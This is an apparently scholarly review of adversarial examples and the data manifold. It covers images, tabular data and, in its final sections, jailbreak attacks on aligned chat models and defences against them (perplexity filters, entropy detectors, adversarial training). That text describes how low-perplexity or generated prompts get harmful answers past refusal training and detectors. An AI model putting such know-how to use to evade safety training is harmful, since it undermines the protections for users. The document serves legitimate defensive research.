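Most successful attacks show only that the altered input passed a defense's approximate test for being on the data manifold. Feinman et al., Ma et al. and GeoDetect all measured the manifold in a network's activations. An attacker can make those activations look ordinary by adding a faint pattern to the pixels, without making the image more natural. PixelDefend worked on pixels, but a high probability under its generative model is also poor evidence that an image is natural.

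On MNIST, evading the density detector required changes about 1.9 times as large as usual, whereas Shamir and colleagues found that attacks confined to their approximate manifold needed changes 3.6 times as large. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differed, but it suggests that the attacker didn't have to return to the manifold to evade the detector.

Defense-GAN differs because the attack on it uses images that, in principle, lie exactly on the generator's manifold. If those images are clear digits with the original label, they are on-manifold adversarial examples. If the generator also produces malformed or ambiguous digits, they may instead be generator errors. The 0% figure alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

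An exact projection would remove this uncertainty. On FONTS, where Stutz and colleagues knew the manifold exactly, the closest point on the manifold to an adversarial example was almost always the original image, so projection would have undone nearly all of those attacks. An adaptive attacker could still aim for a different point on the manifold, but only one within 2ε of the original. This is because the attack moves the image by at most ε, and projection then moves it by at most another ε, since the original is on the manifold and within that distance.

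With a perfect projection, robustness would depend on how often the classifier is wrong about natural inputs within that distance. On-manifold attacks rarely found such errors on Squiggles, but nearly always did on OM-ImageNet.

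## The set of inputs a classifier accepts, and what robust training changes

The defences in the last section all needed an approximation of the data manifold. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli started from the classifier instead. They compared the set of inputs it confidently assigns to a class with the natural images of that class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that the set has about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while the natural images have about 10. They argue that this mismatch causes adversarial examples.

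### Sampling what a network accepts

They call the set a perceptual manifold. For a class c and images with D pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

PM = { x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > p₀ }

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to the class, and p₀ is 0.9 in most of the experiments. Each sample starts as an image of uniform random noise. Gradient steps then raise log p(c | x), with pixel values clipped to [0, 1], until the network is more than 90% confident. This is similar to a PGD attack on noise, but without a perturbation budget.

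They estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along their main directions:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, PR is 10. If one of those ten directions has nine times the variance of each of the other nine, PR falls to 3.6.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates the dimension d of a set of samples from the ratio of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. This ratio exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d), so its median is about 1.41 if d is 2 and 1.0014 if d is 500. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d, so the method gives only a lower bound when d is high.

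| Network | Pixel values | Accepted set, PR | Accepted set, two neighbours | Natural images, PR | Natural images, two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | 3,060 | at least 500 | 10 | 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | 250 | 150 | 10 | 24 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | 20 | 45 |
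| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured | 20 | not measured |

For CLIP, the accepted set contains the images whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with a caption's embedding. Natural images typically score only about 0.3 with a simple caption, and white noise about 0.25, so this threshold excludes ordinary photographs of cats. Salvatore and colleagues also tried a meaningless string of letters as the caption. Its accepted set had about the same dimension as those of real captions, and the samples looked like noise in both cases. The high dimension therefore seems to depend little on the concept in the caption.

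### From dimension to distance

A set that extends in more directions should, on average, be closer to a random point. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which the accepted set is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred at a random point of the cube of possible images. The average squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{ 0, √(d/6) − R }²

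where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The difference between two random points has a variance of 1/6 in every coordinate. The ellipsoid can't reach into the D − d directions perpendicular to it, so they contribute (D − d)/6. In the other d directions the difference has a typical length of √(d/6), and only the part beyond R counts.

They drew the semi-axes at random between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. For D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 510 if the ellipsoid has 10 dimensions. If it has all 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives about 11, but their simulation gives about 50. The formula's result is too low because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and doesn't account for how short some of the axes are.

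The model shows that dimension can matter, but it describes real attacks poorly. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a squared ℓ2 change of at most 3.0, which is usually too small to reach even the full-dimensional ellipsoid. The difference in dimension between the most robust networks and natural images also has little effect in the model. The formula gives a squared distance of 470 for 250 dimensions, only 8% less than for 10 dimensions, so it provides no reason to expect that closing this remaining gap would make networks much more robust.

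In real networks, the squared distance that gradient ascent covered from noise fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional sets and reached about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. The model's squared distance never exceeds 512, so it can't match the largest measured values. But the measured values are only upper limits, because gradient ascent may not find the nearest accepted point.

### How much of the dimension comes from the noise

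The starting noise would score almost the same as the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Uniform noise varies equally in every pixel, so with unlimited samples its participation ratio is 3,072. With the million samples that Salvatore and colleagues used, chance differences between the estimated variances lower it to about 3,063. By a rough calculation, noise would also score between 450 and 500 with the two-nearest-neighbour method. At the size of ImageNet photographs, a million samples of noise would have a participation ratio of about 131,000, close to the result for the ordinary ResNet-50.

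An ordinary network becomes confident after only tiny changes to the input, so each sample is still nearly identical to the noise image it started from. If the search had started from photographs of trucks, the samples labelled "cat" would presumably have been almost as low-dimensional as those photographs. With a robust network, gradient ascent has to change the noise much more, and the samples no longer vary equally in every direction. The estimated dimension therefore partly measures how far the search had to go, so some of the correlation between dimension and distance comes from the method itself.

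Strictly speaking, every accepted set has full dimension. If the network's confidence changes continuously and is above 90% at some point, it is also above 90% in a small ball around that point, extending in all 3,072 directions. The set of images that a person would call a cat also has full dimension, because a photograph of a cat with faint noise added still shows a cat. The natural photographs in the comparison are only a small part of what people accept.

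A high participation ratio doesn't imply a large volume, because shrinking all the samples towards their centre by a factor of 1,000 would leave the ratio unchanged. No image can have a probability above 90% for two classes at once, so the accepted sets of the ten classes don't overlap and on average fill at most a tenth of image space. Salvatore and colleagues write that the accepted set of an ordinary network fills nearly all of image space, which therefore can't be true of all ten classes.

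An accepted set can also be thin in the places an attack reaches. *Persistent Classification* (2024) measured how strong random noise can be before fewer than 70% of the noisy copies of an image keep the image's label. For VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, goldfinch photographs altered by two kinds of gradient attack tolerated noise only about a twelfth as strong as the originals did. Some of this difference would arise even with a flat boundary if the attack stopped soon after crossing it. In very simple networks trained on MNIST, attacked images tolerated stronger noise than the originals, because fooling those networks took such large changes.

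The evidence that doesn't depend on the estimated dimension is more convincing. A very small change to noise can make an ordinary network classify it as any chosen class with high confidence, while robust networks require much larger changes. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement for the "truck" class, starting from natural images of other classes. These distances were slightly shorter than the distances from noise, but the two measurements were strongly correlated across networks.

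### Whether lower dimension causes robustness

Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, from an ordinary network to that of Bartoldson and colleagues. The higher a network's robust accuracy, the lower the estimated dimension of its accepted sets tended to be, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend. In the few classes with the lowest dimension, some samples from the most robust networks were also recognisable:

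| Robust accuracy of the network | Participation ratio | Classes with recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 on average | none |
| 43.21% | from 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | none |
| 60.04% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | horse, dog |
| 71.07% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | deer, dog, horse |

The correlation does not show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust. Adversarial training moves decision boundaries away from training images, which could both raise robust accuracy and lengthen the search from noise. Robust networks are also less confident. They typically assign a probability of only 60% to 70% to the right class on test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often assign more than 95%. A threshold of 90% therefore excludes many of the photographs that a robust network gets right, and an image has to be more extreme to reach it.

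The accepted set can change while robust accuracy stays the same. Halving all the scores from which a network computes its probabilities changes no labels, so it doesn't affect robust accuracy. But with two classes, an image now reaches 90% confidence only if its original score difference was at least 4.4, instead of 2.2. The accepted set therefore shrinks, and its estimated dimension may change. A better test would be to train networks to have low-dimensional accepted sets without adversarial training, and then attack them.

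Distance to the accepted set is a poor guide to how easily an attack can fool a robust network. An attacker only has to cross the nearest boundary, not make the network 90% confident in a particular wrong class. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues loses about 20 points of accuracy to attacks with a squared length of at most 3.0, while the squared distance to a confident region can be in the hundreds.

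Salvatore and colleagues also argue that non-robust features can't be the whole explanation, because robust training compresses the entire accepted set instead of removing particular features. But a network that ignores faint patterns needs larger and smoother changes before it becomes confident, which would also make the samples vary less evenly. Their frequency measurements fit this second explanation. Samples from the ordinary network contained fine and coarse detail in equal strength, as white noise does. Samples from robust networks had relatively less fine detail, though still more than photographs.

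Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of the accepted set matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance. So although robust training makes the samples vary in fewer directions, these are mostly not the directions in which photographs vary. This is less surprising given that the samples are far from photographs and that adversarial training restricts a network's answers only within a small distance of natural images, as *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) points out. The study tested 17 robust models on images beyond that distance. People often classified these images consistently, but the models often disagreed with them, and a model's robustness on standard benchmarks did not predict how well it agreed with people.

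### Why the gradients of robust networks look meaningful

Robust training has a clearer effect close to photographs. The input gradient measures how strongly a network's score for a class responds to each pixel. Displayed as an image, it usually looks like noise for an ordinary network but often outlines the object for a robust one. Researchers call such outlining gradients perceptually aligned. Changing an image step by step along these gradients can turn it into a rough picture of another class, although the network was trained only to classify.

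Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute the effect to off-manifold robustness, which means that the network responds less to changes off the data manifold than to changes along it. For a network's score f and a small random change u with off-manifold part u_off, they measure this by

ρ = E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ]

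A low ρ means that little of the network's response to noise comes from the off-manifold part. They prove that as the noise becomes very small, ρ equals

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient at x and g_off is its off-manifold part. This is because a small change u moves the score by about ⟨g, u⟩, and for noise with standard deviation σ the average square of that is σ²‖g‖². Low off-manifold sensitivity and a gradient along the manifold are therefore the same property, so the theorem leaves open why robust training produces it.

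Their explanation starts from a training method that adds a penalty on the gradient to the classification loss:

E[ L + λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖² ]

A network needs some on-manifold gradient to tell the classes apart, so reducing g_on eventually raises the classification loss. Reducing g_off doesn't raise the loss on data that lie on the manifold. Training should therefore remove most of the off-manifold gradient first, as weight decay does in the linear example with untrained weights. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for deep networks.

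They tested the prediction with ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, using four kinds of robust training at many strengths: the gradient penalty, a penalty on changes in the output under noise, training on noisy images, and ℓ2 adversarial training. They used an autoencoder to find 128 directions along the approximate manifold at each image. They added random changes of a fixed size to the images, within these directions or perpendicular to them, and measured how much the network's output changed.

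The results fell into three ranges:

- With little or no robust training, the networks responded more to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones.
- As the training got stronger, the off-manifold response fell below the on-manifold response, which stayed roughly constant. The networks were still accurate.
- With even stronger training, the on-manifold response fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply with it.

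Accuracy drops when the on-manifold response starts to fall, which is good evidence for the explanation. The explanation also gives a geometric reason for part of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because a network that becomes insensitive to movement along the manifold loses the ability to tell natural inputs apart.

Most of the gradient can lie off the manifold even if the classifier responds less to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold changes of equal size, because each image has 2,944 off-manifold directions and only 128 on-manifold ones. For example, if the average squared response is four times as large in an on-manifold direction as in an off-manifold one, 85% of the gradient's squared length is off the manifold. Changes along the autoencoder's directions tend to be smooth, while random perpendicular changes look like noise, so the experiment may partly measure a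 loss of sensitivity to fine detail.

Srinivas and colleagues measured how meaningful the gradients look by comparing them with a diffusion model's estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more probable. They scored the similarity with an AlexNet-based measure that agrees well with human judgments of photographs. Similarity was highest at intermediate strengths of robust training, where the networks were accurate and less sensitive off the manifold. It declined when the training was too strong, so more robust training does not always make gradients more meaningful. The comparison depends on the diffusion model, which substitutes for an ideal classifier because none is available.

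For such an ideal classifier, Srinivas and colleagues expect the gradient to lie along a "signal manifold", which contains only the parts of an image that help predict the label. In pictures of cats and dogs with unrelated backgrounds, changing the background would move an image along the data manifold but shouldn't affect the answer. They tested this by placing a letter A above or below each MNIST digit and adding noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was much less sensitive still. The distinction between the two manifolds is less useful for large sets of varied photographs, where the background often helps predict the label.

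*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) also found that ℓ2 adversarial training increased the share of the gradient along the data manifold on every task tested. In ordinary training, this share rose quickly from chance level in the first steps, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. The decline partly agrees with the dimpled manifold model, in which the gradient perpendicular to the manifold grows as the network bends its decision boundary around the training points.

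### Aligning the gradients directly

If robust training moves gradients towards the data manifold, training a network to have such gradients might make it robust. Geyer, Bell and colleagues (2023) tested this on MNIST in *On The Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*. They projected the digits onto their 28 main directions of variation so that they would know the manifold exactly. An ordinary network with two hidden layers still classified the projected digits with 92% accuracy.

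They added a term to the training loss:

L + α · ‖g‖ / ‖P(g)‖

Here P(g) is the part of the gradient in the data directions, and α sets the strength of the term. The ratio is 1 if the whole gradient lies in these directions, and 2 if three quarters of its squared length lies outside them. The experiments compared ordinary training, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, training with the new term, and adversarial training combined with the new term.

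Adversarial training aligned the gradients almost as well as the new term did. But the new term alone made the network only slightly more robust, much less than adversarial training did, and Geyer and colleagues did not consider the improvement under PGD large enough to call the network robust. Combining the two improved accuracy further under the single-step fast gradient attack but not under PGD. They concluded that aligned gradients result from robustness but do not themselves protect a network against attacks that take many steps.

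They suggest that a flat approximation of the manifold can defend only against a linear attack. The loss term may also be responsible, because it constrains the gradient's direction but not its length. Suppose the gradient's on-manifold part has length 1 and its off-manifold part has length 5, so the ratio of its total length to its on-manifold part is 5.1. Training can lower this ratio to 1.02 by increasing the on-manifold part to 25, without reducing the off-manifold part. The gradient is then almost perfectly aligned with the manifold, but the network is about five times as steep and probably easier to fool.

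The term also applies only at the training images. If the gradient changes direction a short distance from an image, a single-step attack can't use the new direction, but PGD can because it recomputes the gradient after every step. Adversarial training includes these nearby points and penalises errors directly, which may be why it produces both aligned gradients and robustness.

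## Text and tabular data

Almost any small change to the pixels of an image gives another valid image, but a small change to a number in a table can give a record that couldn't exist. Text is made of discrete characters and words, so it can't be changed by a small numerical amount. Researchers who study text and tabular data have therefore had to find other ways to define a small change and to decide whether an altered input still looks natural.

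### Records that cannot exist

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing detector that describes each web page by a row of features. One feature records whether the page uses a certain email function, so it must be 0 or 1. An attack designed for images might set it to 0.5, a value no page can have. An attack might also produce a row in which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites, though these values could only occur separately.

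Structure constraints specify the type and range of a single column, and relation constraints specify how columns depend on each other. An attack that ignores them can produce absurd values. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained attack designed for images produced values as high as 247,739 in a column of category codes. *TabularBench* (2024) notes that even attacks designed for tables often disregard relation constraints.

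The designer of a dataset usually knows its structure constraints, but the relation constraints have to be found. Ben-Tov and colleagues extract them from the data as "denial constraints", which are lists of conditions that can't all hold at once:

not (p₁ and p₂ and … and pₘ)

In the phishing example, p₁ could be "100% of links are empty" and p₂ "more than 0% of links are external". Rules found this way can be too loose and admit impossible records, or too strict and exclude real ones. CaFA first looks for a change that causes a misclassification and satisfies the structure constraints. A solver then adjusts the record until it also satisfies the relation constraints. This adjustment is a kind of projection onto the set of possible records, used here by the attacker rather than the defender.

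Constraints limit the changes an attacker can make, and an earlier group had concluded from low attack success rates that constraints make models more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached a success rate of 87.6% under the same type of constraint, compared with at most 60.0% before. At least part of the apparent robustness therefore came from using a weak attack.

Tables also lack a natural measure of distance. A common encoding gives each category its own coordinate, which is 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the others. Switching categories then always moves the record by √2 ≈ 1.41 in the ℓ2 norm, however similar the two categories are. An ℓ2 budget of 1 would rule out every such switch but still let a numerical column move by one standard deviation, if the numerical columns are scaled to unit variance. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) lists several proposed measures of how noticeable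 a change to a table is, but notes that nobody had compared them with each other or with human judgments.

### Attacks through a tabular autoencoder

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of mixed columns by attacking the latent code of a variational autoencoder, as others had done with images. The encoder turns categories and numbers into a single code z of 8 or 16 numbers. The attack looks for a small change to z that makes the classifier mislabel the decoded record. The decoder always outputs a valid category, but the decoded record may violate relation constraints.

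To judge whether an attacked record still fits the data, they measure how far its code lies from the average code m of the training data, taking the covariance Σ of those codes into account:

MD(z) = √( (z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m) )

A record counts as an outlier if this distance exceeds a threshold based on the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution. They then combine the success rate and the outlier rate into an "in-distribution success rate":

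IDSR = success rate × (1 − outlier rate)

They tested six datasets and three types of classifier. These are the results for a standard neural network, with PGD on the original columns for comparison:

| Dataset | Categorical columns | PGD: success | PGD: outliers | PGD: IDSR | Latent attack: success | Latent attack: outliers | Latent attack: IDSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 8 of 12 | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
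| Phishing | 29 of 86 | 96.8% | 100% | 0.0% | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| German (credit) | 11 of 19 | 89.5% | 21.3% | 70.4% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Electricity (prices) | 1 of 8 | 62.6% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 80.2% | 3.0% | 77.8% |
| PenDigits (pen strokes) | 0 of 16 | 85.4% | 0.5% | 85.0% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 85.8% |
| Covertype (forests) | 44 of 54 | 95.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 56.7% |

PGD hardly ever produced outliers on the two datasets with at most one categorical column, but often did on the others, which suggests that discrete columns are the main difficulty. The phishing data have 28 yes-or-no columns, which allow about 268 million combinations, but only 11,430 records. An attack that changes these columns freely will nearly always produce a combination that the data don't contain. He et al. also let PGD change each feature by up to half its range, and a smaller limit would probably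 have produced fewer outliers.

Attacking the latent code doesn't guarantee a natural record. With PGD run on the code instead of the columns, 79.4% of the attacked Adult records were outliers, slightly more than with ordinary PGD. The paper's own attack did better because it penalises large changes to the code. Latent attacks also need a good autoencoder. The German dataset has only 1,000 records, and the autoencoder reproduced just 74% of its categorical values. None of the latent attacks on that dataset succeeded more than 18.1% of the time.

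The outlier test also has weaknesses. It uses the code space of the same autoencoder that the attack uses, which favours latent attacks. The published formula compares the distance with a threshold meant for the squared distance. For a code of 16 numbers, this sets the limit at 26.3 instead of 5.1, so the test would be very lenient if the implementation follows the formula. The IDSR multiplies the two rates, which gives the share of attacks that both succeed and fit the data only if success and fit are independent. If half of the attacks succeed and exactly those are outliers, the true share is zero but the IDSR is 25%.

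As with the image attacks on latent codes, the true label may change. He and colleagues trained their autoencoder to separate the classes, so moving a code from one class to the other may produce a record that really belongs to the second.

### Probability under a language model

For text, the usual substitute for distance from the manifold is probability under a language model, which predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from those before it. The standard measure is perplexity:

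PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Perplexity is the counterpart for text of the bits per dimension that Song and colleagues computed for images.

Much of this work concerns chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. For these models, an adversarial prompt is one that gets a harmful answer anyway, so there is no true label to preserve. Often there is no perturbation budget either. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, argue that people don't check these inputs, so an attacker gains little by making a change invisible.

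Jain and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on prompts that contained automatically optimised strings, which usually look like gibberish. At most 1% of these prompts passed the filter on any of five models. But the filter rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked the text in short sections. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, also had trouble with false alarms and reduced them by training a classifier on both perplexity and length. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

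Optimised strings don't have to be improbable. In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that the attack lost its effect when the search also had to keep perplexity low. They suggested that filters might work better for text than for images, though better search methods could change this. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reported that perplexity perfectly separated ordinary attack strings from natural prompts in a harmless test task, but that adapted strings had much lower perplexity than the natural prompts. High perplexity therefore resulted from particular search methods, much as only some attacks on images produced low-density inputs.

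In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) instead look for a change within the prompt. At each token, they measure how uncertain the model is about the next one. They compare this with the model's usual uncertainty on the developer's instructions, add up the excess, and raise an alarm when the total gets too high. They tested this on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to control for perplexity. On one model, the AUC was 88%, and 79.6% of the alarms fell inside the adversarial part of the prompt, compared with 17% to 46% for alarms based on the perplexity of short sections. The method is useful, but much less accurate than the nearly perfect detection of the 2023 strings.

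Perplexity is also a poor guide to meaning. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Replacing "good" with "bad" raises it to 237 and reverses the correct sentiment label, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045 but leaves the label unchanged. The values also depend on which language model computes them, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out.

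### Returning text embeddings to the manifold

A text classifier usually turns a passage into an embedding vector before choosing a label. Embeddings are continuous, so the geometric ideas from images apply to them directly. In *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen and Luu (2022) trained a generative adversarial network on the embeddings of natural texts and measured the distance from a new embedding to the closest one the network could generate.

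For film reviews, attacks that replaced words moved the embeddings away from the approximate manifold, while replacing the same share of words with random synonyms barely changed their distance from it. Random synonyms are a more informative control than random noise in images, because that noise is almost entirely off-manifold.

As with detectors that use a network's activations, the result is more informative about the classifier than about language, because a successful attack has to move the embedding across a decision boundary. Nguyen and Luu assume that natural embeddings form several separate clusters. If different classes lie in different clusters, the boundary probably runs through the gaps between them. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes would then leave the embedding in a gap, even if the altered text reads naturally.

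Their defence replaces each embedding with the closest generated one before classification. The table shows the accuracy of the language model BERT on news articles (AG News) and reviews (IMDB and Yelp). The attack, BERT-Attack, swaps words for others that fit the context. The comparison column gives the best of three earlier defences.

| Dataset | Clean, no defence | Clean, projection | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, best earlier defence | Attacked, projection |
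|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.4% | 94.3% | 39.0% | 52.3% | 55.2% |
| IMDB | 92.2% | 92.2% | 1.0% | 30.7% | 33.7% |
| Yelp | 95.3% | 95.2% | 2.8% | 43.8% | 28.6% |

The projection barely reduced clean accuracy and greatly improved accuracy under attack, although an earlier defence did better on Yelp. Nguyen and Luu suggest that reviews are easier to attack because they are longer. The attack could change up to 30% of the words in a news article but only 10% in a review, which at average lengths is about 16 words for an article and 31 for an IMDB review.

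Accuracy under attack on IMDB fell from 33.7% to 4.3% when the manifold was approximated with a generator whose outputs form one connected region, which fits the view that natural data lie on several separate manifolds. Adding gradient descent to the search for the closest generated embedding didn't help, giving accuracies between 26.5% and 33.1%. Nguyen and Luu suspect that a more thorough search finds embeddings that the generator can produce but that natural text would not have.

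Some of the protection may come from randomness instead. The projection picks the best of several randomly drawn codes, so repeated queries with the same text can get different answers, which can mislead an attack that tests one word swap at a time. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) cites studies in which randomising the input alone disabled many adversarial texts. Nguyen and Luu used standard attacks, not ones designed to get around the projection.

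### Covering more of the prompt distribution

Fluent adversarial prompts may not be unusual inputs. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) points out that a model may refuse a request in one wording but answer it in another, or in translation. Such prompts are ordinary language, but the safety training didn't include them. Adversarial training protects the model on inputs close to its training examples, so it can miss these prompts.

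Hu and colleagues distinguish two types of adversarial prompt. Data-specific prompts are likely to lead to harmful answers under the natural distribution of text, so they should work on many models. Model-specific prompts exploit the quirks of one model. The distinction resembles the one between the shared features described by Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran's "bugs". In Hu and colleagues' tests, prompts from a generative model of text transferred to five other models much more often than optimised strings did. This result fits their distinction, but transfer is only indirect evidence of how probable a prompt is in natural language.

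They then added generated prompts to adversarial training, which also perturbs the embeddings of each prompt. A theorem justifies this by bounding how much the expected robust loss can differ between the real and generated distributions. If the loss never exceeds M in size and the generated distribution is within a total variation distance t of the real one on average, the difference is at most 2Mt. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. The bound serves the same purpose as the one Sehwag and colleagues proved for generated images, but nobody can compute t for natural language.

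The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, an open chat model, on 100 harmful requests. Lower success rates are better for the defender. The last column shows the score on a test of whether the model still answers harmless questions.

| Training | At least one of five attacks succeeded | Generated prompts | Optimised strings | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 98% | 39% | 0.660 |
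| Perturbed embeddings | 88% | 88% | 4% | 0.464 |
| Perturbed embeddings and optimised strings | 77% | 77% | 4% | 0.456 |
| Generated prompts only | 88% | 23% | 20% | 0.536 |
| Generated prompts and perturbed embeddings | 36% | 32% | 8% | 0.464 |

On Qwen2.5 14B, another open model, the combined method reduced the share of requests where any attack succeeded to 18%, compared with 75% for the best earlier method. The model's helpfulness score fell from 0.748 to 0.464.

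The combined method improves on earlier methods almost entirely against generated prompts. The test prompts came from the same kind of generator as the training prompts, though for a different set of requests, so the training resembled this attack most. On Llama, the combined method did slightly worse against optimised strings than three of the four earlier methods. The results show that covering a neglected part of the distribution in training protects that part, but they are weaker evidence of protection against new kinds of prompt.

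Two further experiments suggest that the choice of training prompts mattered more than their number. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of effective generated prompts per request from 1 to 16, the success rate of generated prompts in attacks fell from 54% to 22%. But when they trained on the 16 least effective of 1,000 generated prompts, 61% of these attacks succeeded, more than after training on a single effective prompt per request.

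*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains against the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data, which in practice means giving more weight to the hardest adversarial examples. Reweighting makes better use of the existing examples, but apart from small changes to their embeddings, it can't supply wordings that the training set lacks.
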